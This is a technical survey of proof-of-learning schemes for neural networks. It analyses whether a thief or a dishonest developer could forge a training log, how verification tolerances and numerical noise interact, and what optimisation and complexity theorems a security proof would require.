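| Network | Average distance between two runs | Average length of one weight vector | Implied angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 71.5 | 55.5 | 80° |
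| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 44.6 | 81° |

The angle follows from the other two columns by the law of cosines. Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the finished models have only a little in common. The distances varied little, with a spread of about 0.2 for each network. Retraining honestly and hoping to reach the same weights is not a workable forgery, so a thief has to make some use of W_T. In a strictly convex problem, by contrast, every successful run ends at the same point.

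Fang and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that the true distance is zero and rejected it, with p-values below 10⁻⁷². This adds almost nothing, because distances can't be negative, so the test would reject zero for any set of runs that ended consistently apart, even by only a thousandth of a unit. Comparing the distance with the length of the weight vectors is much more informative.

Distance between weights also exaggerates how different two models are. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 16 neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, each giving a different list of weights, possibly far from the original. A distance of 71.5 therefore doesn't show that two runs learned different things.

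A thief could therefore claim a reordered copy of the stolen model, which is just as useful as the original. This gives the thief a vast number of possible endpoints, some of which may lie much closer to a given random start than the original weights do. The experiments measured the distance to only one endpoint.

### Trying to steer a new run

To test directly whether inventing a training run takes less computation than real training, one can start from new random weights and try to reach W_T with valid training steps. The cheater has the real training data, as in Fang and colleagues' threat model, so the test is harder for PoL to pass than if the data were secret.

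They first tested whether a cheater could invent a training run by choosing the order of the pictures. Earlier research showed that choosing which examples go into each batch can reproduce a given update, but only between weights from the same run. Here the starting weights came from outside the stolen model's run. From each starting point, they took one training step on a single picture, measured whether the weights moved closer to W_T, and repeated this for every picture in the training set. No picture brought the weights closer, whether the starting weights were random or came from models already trained for up to 200 epochs on the stolen model's answers.

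Because a batch's update is the average of its pictures' updates, Fang and colleagues conclude that reordering is unlikely to work. The inference is reasonable but has a gap. If r is the move that would lead from the current weights to W_T, and u is the actual update, the new squared distance is

‖r − u‖² = ‖r‖² − 2r·u + ‖u‖²

An update u brings the weights closer to the target only if 2r·u exceeds ‖u‖², where r is the vector from the current weights to the target. Suppose the target lies 10 units to the east. One picture would move the weights 0.1 east and 2 north, and another would move them 0.1 east and 2 south. Either update alone would leave the weights farther from the target, but their average moves the weights straight toward it. So a batch can bring the weights closer even when none of its pictures would do so alone, unless the steps are so short that ‖u‖² is negligible.

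In 270,000 dimensions, this sideways movement is large enough that a step of length 2 in a random direction has practically no chance of ending closer to a target 71 units away. Geometry, as well as training, may therefore partly explain why all 50,000 pictures failed. Measuring r·u directly would separate the two effects. A thief also doesn't need every step to end closer to W_T, since a valid route might curve away before returning.

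The second attempt used synthetic data. The cheater alternated between adjusting the data to bring the weights closer to W_T and training the model on the adjusted data. When the distance to W_T fell, the training loss tended to rise, and vice versa. The model never came close enough to W_T to complete a forgery.

In a third experiment, Fang and colleagues let the cheater alter the optimiser itself, which the PoL rules don't permit. This worked better, and on ResNet-20 the distance to W_T fell steadily in all five repetitions. But it was still far above zero after as much computation as 200 epochs of honest training. The verifier should therefore restrict which optimisers a log may declare, because an unusual optimiser gives a cheater more control over the path the weights take.

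Fang and colleagues conclude from these failures that c-cheap algorithms for deep networks probably don't currently exist, and they expect any future ones to come from progress in learning theory. The evidence comes from three methods, all of which judged progress by straight-line distance, tried on two image classifiers. It suggests that an ordinary thief is unlikely to forge a training run quickly, but it gives no lower bound on the computation a better method would need.

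The tolerance also makes the thief's task easier. If the verifier allows an error of δ, the thief's final step only has to land within δ of W_T. Under exact replay, it has to match all 270,000 weights to the last bit.

### How many runs share an endpoint?

Even with exact matching, counting shows that other valid runs to the same weights almost certainly exist. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights of 32 bits each, or 8.64 million bits in total, so there are at most 2 to the power of 8.64 million possible sets of final weights. Recording how one epoch divides 50,000 pictures into a sequence of batches takes about 429,000 bits, and recording 200 epochs takes about 86 million. There are therefore vastly more ways to order the data than possible sets of final weights.

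If the starting weights are fixed and the arithmetic is reproducible to the bit, each order of the data leads to one set of final weights. When the possible orders vastly outnumber the possible sets of final weights, a great many orders must lead to the same set. Sets that only a few orders reach account for a negligible share of all orders, so nearly every honest run ends at exactly the same weights as an enormous number of other valid runs of the same length.

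A model may have more than one valid history, so PoL has to depend on the others being hard to find or taking at least as much computation as the original. There may even be a valid run to the stolen weights about a tenth as long as the original, because after 21 epochs the possible data orders already outnumber the possible sets of weights. But all the 21-epoch runs might end at other weights, and even if one reaches W_T, nobody knows how to find it without trying an impossibly large number of orders.

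### Can different data produce the same update?

Researchers also dispute whether two different batches can lead from the same checkpoint to the same next checkpoint. If they can, a verifier can't tell from the log which batch the trainer used. This is of little use to a thief, who lacks the intermediate checkpoints, but a developer who trained on forbidden data could try to keep all the checkpoints and replace only the incriminating batches.

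*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, by Thudi and colleagues, introduced a definition of forging. A data set D′ forges D with error ε if every exact log made from D has a counterpart with the same checkpoints but batches from D′, in which each step is accurate to within ε. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* uses a narrower version that concerns the logs of a single model, which is enough for a developer who wants to deny having trained on a particular record.

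The theory of Thudi and colleagues gives different answers depending on whether the error ε is zero. At zero error, two data sets can forge each other only if they can produce exactly the same sequences of weights (Theorem 1), but the theorem does not establish how often this is possible. For any error above zero, Theorem 3 shows that if a cheater can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data, almost every data set is part of a larger one that a completely separate data set can forge.

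The reason is that averaging hides individual examples. Suppose the update from one random example has variance σ². The average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b, so by Chebyshev's inequality a batch's update misses the overall average by ε or more with probability at most

σ² / (b · ε²)

If the updates from two batches are each within ε of the overall average, they are within 2ε of each other. As the batch size b grows, almost all batches give nearly the same update, so one can replace another.

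However, the batches may have to be enormous. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls to 1% at a million examples. At 128 examples it is about 78, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. These figures are for a single step. The bound for complete logs is far weaker because it has to cover every step of every possible log. The theorem shows that no positive tolerance is safe against a cheater with unlimited data, but it doesn't show that forging works at ordinary batch sizes.

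Thudi and colleagues therefore tested it on LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They searched the rest of the training set for batches that could replace one containing a particular example. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the error was about 10⁻⁶. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 other pictures, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. They considered this good evidence that forging is practical.

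### How small is small enough?

Baluta and colleagues took the opposite view in 2023. They argued that a verifier with the original software, hardware and random seeds should accept no error, since the computation is deterministic, according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024). They gave conditions that a verifier can check on actual checkpoints, and showed that existing methods couldn't exactly forge the updates in the earlier experiments. This is compatible with Thudi and colleagues' finding that the errors can be small, because Baluta and colleagues showed only that they weren't zero.

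Suliman and colleagues compared the forging errors with honest noise. They trained four networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and repeated each step of each log ten times. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest honest error was about 10⁻⁶, on a small language model. For LeNet, it was about 10⁻⁸ when the steps were repeated on the same GPU and 10⁻⁷ on a different type of Nvidia GPU. Batch size and the number of weights had little effect, but lower precision increased the errors, which reached 6 × 10⁻⁴ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training.

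The forging methods did much worse than that. When the cheater had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest errors in 32-bit arithmetic and in the more precise of two 16-bit formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing one example in a large batch was easier, but the error ranged from about the size of honest noise in some bfloat16 cases to nearly 100,000 times that in other settings.

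Suliman and colleagues trace this variation to the model's loss on the example being replaced. If the model already classifies a picture well, the picture contributes little to the update, and the cheater can swap it for another that the model also classifies well. Early in training, most pictures still have large gradients, so a good replacement is hard to find. A developer has to replace a forbidden example in every epoch, including the early ones, so a verifier who checks every step needs to catch only one bad replacement.

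These results favour the verifier if the tolerance can be set close to the noise in honest training, which isn't always possible. With the deterministic option switched on, LeNet's error was zero on the same GPU but about 10⁻⁶ between two types of GPU, which was larger than with the option off. A verifier who allowed for that difference would accept errors as large as those in Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries. The tolerances in the PoL experiments were far looser. Fang and colleagues allowed 0.57 for ResNet-20, hundreds of thousands of times larger than LeNet's error between GPU types. The networks and checkpoint intervals differ, so the comparison is rough, but a tolerance of that size would probably let a developer replace the data unnoticed.

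*zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a developer has removed data from a model, distinguishes exact forgery, with zero error, from approximate forgery, with a small positive error. But its formal definition requires the difference between the two gradients to be below ε for every ε above zero, which only identical gradients satisfy. Approximate forgery therefore makes sense only if ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand.

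### Exact matches

Existing forgeries draw their replacements from the training set, so Suliman and colleagues also asked whether any other data could give exactly the same gradient. They prove that it can't for fully connected networks (in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before) and a batch of one example. The gradient of the first layer's weights is the input multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient of its biases is the error signal alone, so dividing the first by the second recovers the input. This requires at least one first-layer neuron to have a non-zero error signal. If every first-layer neuron is switched off for two pictures with the same label, both pictures give the same gradient.

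Larger batches are different, because the gradient adds up the contributions of several examples, and changes to one can cancel changes to another. Let d be the number of values in each input, b the batch size and d₁ the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient if

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

The left side is the number of values the cheater can change, and the right side is the number of equations that are enough to keep the gradient the same. For 32 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each and a first layer of 8 neurons, there are 25,088 values and 6,528 equations, so the condition holds easily. With 100 neurons, the batch would need at least 115 digits to meet the condition. If the first layer has as many neurons as the input has pixels, no batch is large enough.

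The batches they constructed this way had errors of about 10⁻⁷, small enough to pass as rounding noise. But the theorem allows any real number as a pixel value, while a genuine image file allows only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a verifier can immediately reject batches with impossible pixels. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a matching batch of valid images, and they conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

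Counting again shows that different batches can lead to the same weights, so the existence of a match isn't the main obstacle. A CIFAR-10 picture takes 24,576 bits, so a batch of 128 takes about 3.1 million, fewer than the 8.64 million bits in ResNet-20's weights. At that size, two batches need not lead to the same weights. With more than about 350 pictures per batch, there are more possible batches than possible weights, so at least two valid batches must give exactly the same result. But most of these pictures would be random static, and a developer needs a match for one particular batch, which counting doesn't guarantee.

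*The Measure of Deception* bounds the volume of the set of substitute batches for any given sequence of batches, and makes assumptions about how the data arise only to turn volumes into probabilities. Its analysis of batches also assumes that the loss is smooth, which isn't true for many common networks because their neurons switch on abruptly. A small volume means that random data will rarely work, but a cheater may still be able to solve for a match, just as a line has no volume but is easy to find if you know its equation.

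Precedence would remain unproven even if no one could forge a single step exactly. The many valid runs that end at the same ResNet-20 weights use different batches. If different batches always lead from the same checkpoint to different weights, two such runs must separate at the first batch on which they differ and meet again by the end. Unforgeable steps would therefore guarantee that the runs take different routes, but would not establish how much computation it takes to find one.

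## What would a theory of optimisation have to show?

A security proof for replay-based PoL would require proving Fang and colleagues' three assumptions. Nobody has proved them for deep networks, but we can state the theorems required.

A noise theorem would tell the verifier how far an honest log can differ from a replay:

*For every checkpoint a prover may log, every sequence of k batches and every pair of permitted machines, the verifier can compute a region that contains the honest result of the next k steps with probability at least 1 − α. No region half that size would do.*

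A selection theorem would justify skipping most of the run:

*A rule picks m intervals to replay, using the committed log and fresh random numbers. For every log in which some interval ends outside its region, the rule picks such an interval with probability at least 1 − β.*

A cost theorem would establish precedence:

*Train a model honestly and call the result W_T. For every forging program of limited length that spends less than C, including any preparation, the probability that it outputs a log ending at W_T with every interval inside its region is at most γ.*

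Together these would be enough. A forged log either has an interval outside its region, which the verifier misses with probability at most β, or has none, which happens with probability at most γ. A forged log therefore passes with probability at most β + γ. An honest log with n checks fails with probability at most nα. With 1,000 checks, α = 0.001%, β = 1% and γ = 0.1%, the verifier would reject at most 1% of honest logs and accept at most 1.1% of forged ones.

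These theorems are difficult mainly because they must hold in every case. The noise theorem has to cover checkpoints that no honest run would reach, because a cheater decides which checkpoints go into the log and could choose places where the region is unusually large. The selection theorem has to cover a log with one false interval among 782. The cost theorem has to cover programs nobody has thought of yet, and it has to do so for a typical trained model, because showing that forgery is hard for a few unusual models would not protect the rest.

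### A case where the theory is complete

All three questions have answers for a very simple model. Suppose the model is a single weight w that should end up as the average of a million numbers xᵢ. The loss is half the mean squared distance:

L(w) = (1/2n) · Σᵢ (w − xᵢ)²

This is a quadratic with curvature 1, and its minimum w\* is the average. The gradient is w − w\*, so if the trainer uses all the data at every step, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η. The whole trajectory then has a closed form:

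wₜ = w\* + (1 − η)ᵗ · (w₀ − w\*)

Let the average be 3, the learning rate 0.1 and the starting weight 13. The weight is about 6.49 after 10 steps and within 10⁻⁸ of the average after 200.

The noise theorem is easy here. If two machines round differently by at most 10⁻⁷ at each step, their results differ by at most

10⁻⁷ · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10⁻⁶

however long the run is. The verifier can set δ to 10⁻⁶ with a proof that no honest log will fail, and a much smaller δ would reject some honest logs.

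The selection question also has a good answer, at least for a verifier who cares only about the final weight. The verifier can replay the last 153 steps and ignore the rest. If the weight was within 10 of the average when those steps began, the final weight will be within 10⁻⁶ of the average, even if earlier steps were false.

The cost theorem, however, is false. A thief who has the final weight knows the average to within 10⁻⁸. The thief can pick a new starting weight of −5 and compute every checkpoint from the formula 3 − 8 · 0.9ᵗ. After 200 steps this log also ends within 10⁻⁸ of the average, and even a verifier who replays every step will accept it. The thief makes the log without reading any of the million numbers, which an honest run reads 200 times.

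Fang and colleagues point out that in any convex problem with a single minimum, a thief can reach the stolen weights by training to convergence. For this quadratic, the thief can reach them without training.

The quadratic example exaggerates what a thief gains from knowing the final weight, because anyone could compute the average in one pass through the data, which makes most of the honest run unnecessary. There is still a closed form with many weights, but the distance to the minimum shrinks at a different rate in each direction, and the thief has to compute those rates from the data. For n examples and d weights, that takes roughly nd² + d³ multiplications, compared with about 2nd for each training step. With a million examples and 100 weights, the formula saves work only if the run is longer than about 50 steps. For a model the size of ResNet-20, the table of curvatures alone would have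 about 73 billion entries. In a real network, those entries would also change as the weights moved.

Random batches make forgery harder too. If mₜ is the average of the batch at step t, then

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) · wₜ + η · mₜ

and the thief can't fill in the checkpoints without reading the batches. The final weight is a weighted sum of the batch averages, so a thief who wants to land on a particular value has to choose batches whose weighted sum hits a target. With one weight and some tolerance this is easy. With many weights and exact matching, it starts to look like the subset-sum problem, where one has to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Cryptographers believe that some random versions of that problem are hard. Even here, then, a complete formula for the trajectory doesn't say how hard forgery is. It turns a question about optimisation into one about combinatorics.

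The example also shows that the three theorems are in tension. The factor of 0.9 that wipes out rounding errors also wipes out the difference between starting points, which lets the thief fabricate a training history. A theory showing that deep networks train in this orderly way would give the verifier an excellent δ, but it would probably also give the thief a shortcut. Better theory could therefore show that PoL is not robust.

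### How far do honest errors spread?

For deep networks, the noise theorem needs to predict the growth factor 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. As before, errors grow once h exceeds 2/η.

Training seems to settle close to the point where such a prediction is hardest. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on the whole data set at every step. The largest curvature tended to rise to about 2/η and then stay near it. At exactly 2/η the growth factor is −1, so an error flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking. If the curvature stays 5% below 2/η for 100 steps, an error in that direction shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size. If it stays 5% above, the error grows about 14,000-fold. Mistaking one case for the other would therefore change the predicted error by a factor of about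 500 million.

These figures come from a linear approximation, which fails once the oscillations become large. In real networks the oscillations bring the curvature back down, so training doesn't diverge. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, by Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), derives equations for the average path of several optimisers in this regime, and the predictions match experiments well. This is probably the closest existing theory to what a verifier needs, but it averages out the oscillations and covers training on the full data set. A verifier has to compare two individual runs with small batches, and needs to know how far apart the oscillations can carry them.

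Stochastic models of SGD often treat the weights as a particle that rolls downhill while random kicks push it about, and they can describe how widely the weights spread. The kicks represent the random choice of batches. But a PoL log records that choice, so the only randomness left when a verifier repeats the training is the much smaller numerical noise, which these models leave out.

A verifier could also measure the local growth factor at each logged checkpoint instead of predicting it. This takes extra gradient computations but no general theory. But a cheater could log checkpoints where the growth factor is very large, and the verifier would then have to allow a very large error. Rejecting such checkpoints is safe only if honest training never visits them, and proving this would again require a theory of which regions training passes through.

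### Which false steps matter?

In the form stated above, the selection theorem can't let a verifier do much better than replaying everything unless false intervals leave some visible trace. A more promising version would ignore harmless false steps and guarantee that the verifier catches any log whose false steps changed the finished model's behaviour by more than a stated amount.

Two lines of research come close to this. The first uses influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) brought to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, to estimate how a finished model would change if one training example had been given slightly less weight. The estimate assumes that the model is at a minimum and that the change is small. A cheater can make a large change, and can look for one where the estimate is wrong. Even an accurate estimate for a typical example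 would not be enough, because the selection theorem requires an upper limit on the effect of the most damaging step.

Stability bounds give upper limits on how far apart two training runs can drift. *Train Faster, Generalize Better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) derives such bounds for runs that differ in one training example. For non-convex losses, each step can multiply the difference by up to 1 + ηb, where η is the learning rate and b is the largest possible curvature. If ηb is 0.1, a difference can grow by a factor of about 14,000 in 100 steps, and over the 78,200 steps of the ResNet-20 run the bound becomes meaningless. Hardt and colleagues keep the total growth moderate by letting the learning rate fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, but few people train large networks that way.

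For the quadratic, the verifier could skip early steps because their effect faded at a known rate. A similar result for networks would show that any change to the weights stops affecting the model's behaviour after a certain number of honest steps. The verifier could then replay only the end of the run. But this is doubtful for the changes an inspector cares about most. Later training on ordinary data is unlikely to remove a backdoor if that data never contains the trigger. It would also help a thief if the effect of early steps faded, since most of the invented history would then have no effect on the stolen model.

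### What does it cost to invent a path?

The lower bound on computation has to apply to every program, and complexity theorists have proved very few bounds of that kind. For natural problems whose answers are easy to check, they generally can't rule out algorithms that take little more time than reading the input and writing the output. A useful bound will therefore almost certainly depend on an unproven hardness assumption, as most of cryptography does.

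Strong lower bounds exist for optimisation, but they apply to programs that learn about the loss only by querying its value and slope at chosen points. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2020) proves such a bound for losses whose slope changes at no more than a fixed rate. For any such program, some loss of this kind requires on the order of 1/ε² queries to find a point where the slope is below ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many queries. Gradient descent achieves this rate, so no program of this type can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

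The bound doesn't protect a PoL log, for three separate reasons:

- The proof constructs a special loss that reveals its structure a little at a time. A real network's loss may be much easier.
- The program sees the loss only through queries, which is what "black-box" means here. A forger has the architecture and, in Fang and colleagues' threat model, the training data, and can look for shortcuts in both.
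- The bound limits how quickly one can find a low point. The thief starts with W_T, which is already such a point, and wants a path to it.

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) removes the black-box restriction. The solver gets a complete description of the loss and must find a point in a square where gradient descent would stop. The paper proves that this problem is complete for CLS (continuous local search), a class of problems in which moving downhill always leads to a solution. This means any problem in the class can be rewritten as an instance of this one, so a method that is fast on every instance would solve the whole class quickly. Many researchers doubt that such a method exists.

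But completeness is a worst-case result. It implies that some losses are hard if anything in CLS is, but these need not include the losses that come from training an image classifier. The hardness also appears only when the solver needs many digits of accuracy, whereas training needs only a rough answer, which gradient descent finds quickly. Here too, the hard part is finding the end point, which the thief already has.

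A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on typical instances. Deciding whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. But in a random network with plenty of roads, known algorithms find such a trip quickly almost every time. Worst-case hardness is therefore useless for security if most instances are easy. In PoL, the typical instance is an honestly trained model, so the theorem needs average-case hardness over the models that training produces.

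The cost theorem must also define which models count as W_T. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper discusses thieves who make a log for a model that merely behaves like the stolen one. If a verifier treated all models with the same loss as equal, the thief could choose whichever was easiest to make a log for. Fang and colleagues link protection against this to how few examples are needed to learn from an oracle, meaning a model that answers queries. They think this is connected to the sample compression conjecture, which says roughly that a small subset of the training examples is always enough to learn a concept, with the subset's size depending on the complexity of the class of concepts. Researchers had been trying to settle that conjecture for 30 years. Fang and colleagues add that there isn't even an agreed way to measure how much work it takes to copy a model's behaviour.

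### How other proofs of work get average-case hardness

Some proof-of-work schemes have a way to get from worst-case hardness to average-case hardness, which the cost theorem lacks. *Proofs of Work from Worst-Case Assumptions* (Ball, Rosen and colleagues, 2018) builds such schemes. One of its starting points is the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of n strings of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never has a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons, and researchers conjecture that no algorithm does much better on the hardest lists. Assumptions like this are called fine-grained because they concern the exponent, here 2, and not only whether a problem is feasible.

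Ball and colleagues rewrite the problem as evaluating a polynomial, with arithmetic modulo a prime number. A polynomial's value at a hard input can be computed from its values at several random inputs. For example, let f(x, y) = xy modulo 101, and suppose we want f(2, 3) but have a program that works only on random inputs.

1. Pick a random direction, say (4, 1), and step along it from (2, 3). This gives the points (6, 4), (10, 5) and (14, 6).
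2. Ask the program for f at these points. It returns 24, 50 and 84.
3. Along this line f is a quadratic in the number of steps, so three values determine it. Extending it back to zero steps gives 3 · 24 − 3 · 50 + 84 = 6, which is f(2, 3).

Because the direction is random, each of the three points looks like a random input on its own. A program that was fast on random inputs could therefore be used to solve any input quickly. If the worst-case conjecture is true, random instances must be hard too, and a verifier can hand out a fresh one as a puzzle.

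Nobody knows how to do this for training histories. The trick above applies to evaluating a function at a given point, but a forger has to search for a log. Even for computing where a given run ends, the polynomial's degree would be far too high. If each training step were a polynomial of degree 3 in the weights, twenty steps would give a polynomial of degree 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the method needs one more random point than the degree. Real networks also contain abrupt switches and rounding, which are not low-degree polynomials.

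Fine-grained assumptions would also be a little too coarse for PoL. They rule out algorithms that reduce the exponent in the running time, but not an algorithm ten times faster than the best known one. If a thief can forge a log with a tenth of the computation that training takes, the assumption that forging takes at least as much computation as training has already failed.

Su, Larangeira and Tanaka, in *Provably Secure Blockchain Protocols from Distributed Proof-of-Deep-Learning*, instead assume how much computation training requires. Their system replaces most of the hashing in a blockchain with training. Miners first solve a small hash puzzle, and the answer fixes a new model's architecture, starting weights and random seed, so they can't pick a convenient start. They may also continue from a model that another miner has published, if they credit it. They then train until the accuracy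 reaches a target and the hash of the result falls below a threshold.

Su and colleagues replace training with an imaginary "training oracle" in their security proof. A miner may query it once per round, and each query carries out one training step. Once the accuracy has passed a certain level, every further query has a fixed chance of reaching the target. They then prove that if fewer than half the miners are corrupt, the blockchain keeps growing, continues to include honest blocks, and doesn't split for long. The theorem can't show that training has no shortcuts, because miners in the model can only make progress by querying the oracle.

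Their own measurements also suggest that the oracle describes training poorly, because training time varies too little. If each step had an independent chance of success, the standard deviation of the waiting time would be about as large as its mean. Hashing behaves roughly this way. Over 20 attempts, the hash puzzle took 433 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 350. Training a digit classifier to 97% accuracy took 82 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only about 10. Su and colleagues assume that at least half of the steps come after success becomes possible, so the standard deviation should have been at least about 40 seconds.

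More recently, *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) uses matrix multiplication, rather than training itself, as the proof-of-work puzzle. The prover chooses the matrices, and producing the proof adds very little computation. The scheme's security depends on a conjecture about solving many random linear equations at once, which cryptographers can study without knowing anything about neural networks. Since training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, a scheme like this could show that someone did about as much arithmetic as a training run needs, but not that the arithmetic belonged to a particular run.

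### Does a proof really need this theory?

The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, claims that nobody can prove or disprove the robustness of Jia and colleagues' protocol without first answering several open questions. The revised version, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, drops the claim about disproof and concludes that nobody can build a provably robust PoL without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

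What Fang and colleagues wrote about disproof was wrong at the time, and the new title fits the evidence much better. One counterexample is enough to disprove a security claim, and the first version already contained forgeries that took less computation than training and passed a check of every update. Under Jia and colleagues' definition, these forgeries disprove robustness for a fixed threshold. The claim could still hold if "robustness" means precedence alone, since Fang and colleagues had no forgery made of valid steps. But they also concluded that attacks which save computation are hard to find in practice, even though they had described two a few pages earlier.

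The other half of the claim is that a proof requires answers to open questions about training. How far this is true depends on which assumption the proof relies on.

The argument is strongest on how much computation a forgery needs. Suppose someone had a program that produced valid logs for stolen models with less computation than training. A verifier that accepts honest logs would accept these too, so the original protocol wouldn't be robust. A proof that the protocol is robust would therefore also prove that no such program exists.

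The answer could still come from outside the study of optimisation. A cryptographer might show that any forger could be used to solve some unrelated hard problem, as Ball and colleagues do for their puzzles. That would establish a fact about training without explaining how networks learn. Understanding how networks learn wouldn't be enough by itself, because the theory is complete for the quadratic and the scheme still fails there.

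The case for reproducibility is weaker. The first version argues that nobody can construct a provably optimal verification method without a precise model of the noise, but a security proof needs only a threshold that works, even if a better one exists. Exact replay doesn't need a noise model.

Representativeness is necessary only if the verifier skips steps and still needs a full guarantee. Without it, the verifier can replay the whole run or accept a weaker guarantee from checking random intervals.

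The paper shows that one protocol depends on three assumptions and that those assumptions lead to open problems. To show that every protocol needs a theory of optimisation, Fang and colleagues would have to start from an arbitrary robust scheme and derive some new fact about training from it. They don't attempt this, and the first version suggests the opposite by recommending cryptography as a basis for "a new class of PoL protocols with formal robustness guarantees". For instance, if a trainer commits to the log before anyone else can see the model, an ownership dispute may no longer depend on how hard it is to invent a history afterward. The revised claim is more careful about disproof but covers more protocols, and the argument for it is no broader than before.

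The governance literature repeats the claim with even fewer qualifications. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Fang and colleagues demonstrate "systemic vulnerabilities" that "depend on advances in understanding optimization to be sufficiently addressed". But the vulnerabilities they demonstrated came from a loose threshold and a predictable choice of steps, and exact replay with random checks would have caught those forgeries without any new theory. Advances in theory may be needed only for a guarantee against forgeries that nobody has yet produced.

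The same survey also mentions a method that avoids the question. In the "probably approximately correct" verification of Goldwasser and colleagues (2021), a weak verifier questions a stronger prover to test whether a model's loss is close to the best possible. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found the model, so the method doesn't need a theory of training trajectories. But for the same reason, passing the test isn't evidence that the prover did the training, since a stolen model can also have a loss close to the best possible.

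## Have newer schemes replaced the heuristics with proofs?

Since Fang and colleagues published their forgeries, several groups have designed schemes to resist them, and two have proved theorems about their designs. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares how much information honest and forged logs contain about the training data. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a paid trainer earns the most by working honestly. Both theorems start from assumptions about the resources cheating requires or the reward it brings.

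### Judging a log by its statistics

*Provenance of Training without Training Data* (Yunpeng Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a check for trainers who can't hand over private data. The verifier sees only the checkpoints and calculates six statistics of the training trajectory. One is the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which should be smaller in honest training. The verifier accepts the log if all six fall within set ranges. The scheme assumes that a thief has at most about a tenth of the training data and that the trainer saves a checkpoint every epoch.

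Chang and colleagues tested it under harder conditions. They gave the forger all the data and the trainer's starting weights, and saved checkpoints only every five epochs. On a small CIFAR-10 network, an honest log and a forged one had the same values for five of the six statistics. The sixth, the largest distance, was higher in the honest log (0.021) than in the forged one (0.019), the reverse of what the scheme needs to detect a forgery. This was a single pair of logs, and several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. But the test shows that the scheme's security depends on what the forger knows and how often the trainer saves checkpoints.

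### A theorem about information

Chang and colleagues wanted to describe forgeries in general instead of testing them one at a time. In their model, the thief has the final weights, the training data and full knowledge of the algorithm, including its random seeds. They set aside forgeries that existing checks already catch, such as logs with suspicious starting weights. Two assumptions then rule out forgeries that they consider infeasible:

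- **Assumption 1:** If a sequence of training programs leads from an honest start to the stolen weights, then either running it costs more than honest training did, or the programs are rigged. Rigged programs end up near the stolen weights whatever data they receive.
- **Assumption 2:** Finding data that make a program produce a chosen update costs more than running the program once, unless the program produces the same update for all data.

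The thief can still either combine real data with a rigged program or claim an honest program with data that don't exist or look nothing like the real data. A rigged program is hard to spot here because provers submit programs that the verifier can run but not read. Jia and colleagues had the prover state the loss function in the log, which would expose the rigging, but Chang and colleagues think rebuilding every prover's algorithm from a description would be too much work for a verifier.

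Their theorem concerns rigged programs. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the data D from seeing the trajectory T:

I(D; T) = H(T) − H(T | D)

Here H(T | D) is the uncertainty that remains about the trajectory once the data are known. If eight batches are equally likely and each leads to a different checkpoint, the checkpoint gives three bits of information about the batch. It gives none if every batch leads to the same checkpoint.

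Theorem 1 states that for any stretch of the log,

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

where D and T come from honest training, and D′ and T′ come from a rigged program that costs less. The proof has three steps:

1. Split the trajectory into single moves and add up the information from each.
2. Treat each move as the program's update plus numerical noise. The entropy of the noise cancels, which leaves the entropy of the update given the current checkpoint.
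3. Compare the totals. Rigged updates have lower entropy because they head for the stolen weights whatever the data, so their total is smaller.

Each step has a gap. The first assumes that, given the current checkpoint, earlier ones give no further information about the next. This is false for a run of many epochs, because each epoch reuses the same images and earlier checkpoints contain information about them.

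The second step wrongly assumes that the entropy of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their entropies. Two fair coin flips have one bit of entropy each, but the total number of heads has only 1.5 bits. Both mistakes overstate the information in a log, whereas the theorem needs a lower bound on the information in an honest log.

The second mistake can reverse the result. Suppose the noise and the honest update are each a random whole number from 0 to 7, so the honest update has three bits of entropy. A rigged update is either 0 or 100, which is one bit. With the noise added, the log contains about 0.7 bits of information about the honest update and a full bit about the rigged one. In real training the noise is usually much smaller than the differences between batches, so this probably matters little in practice.

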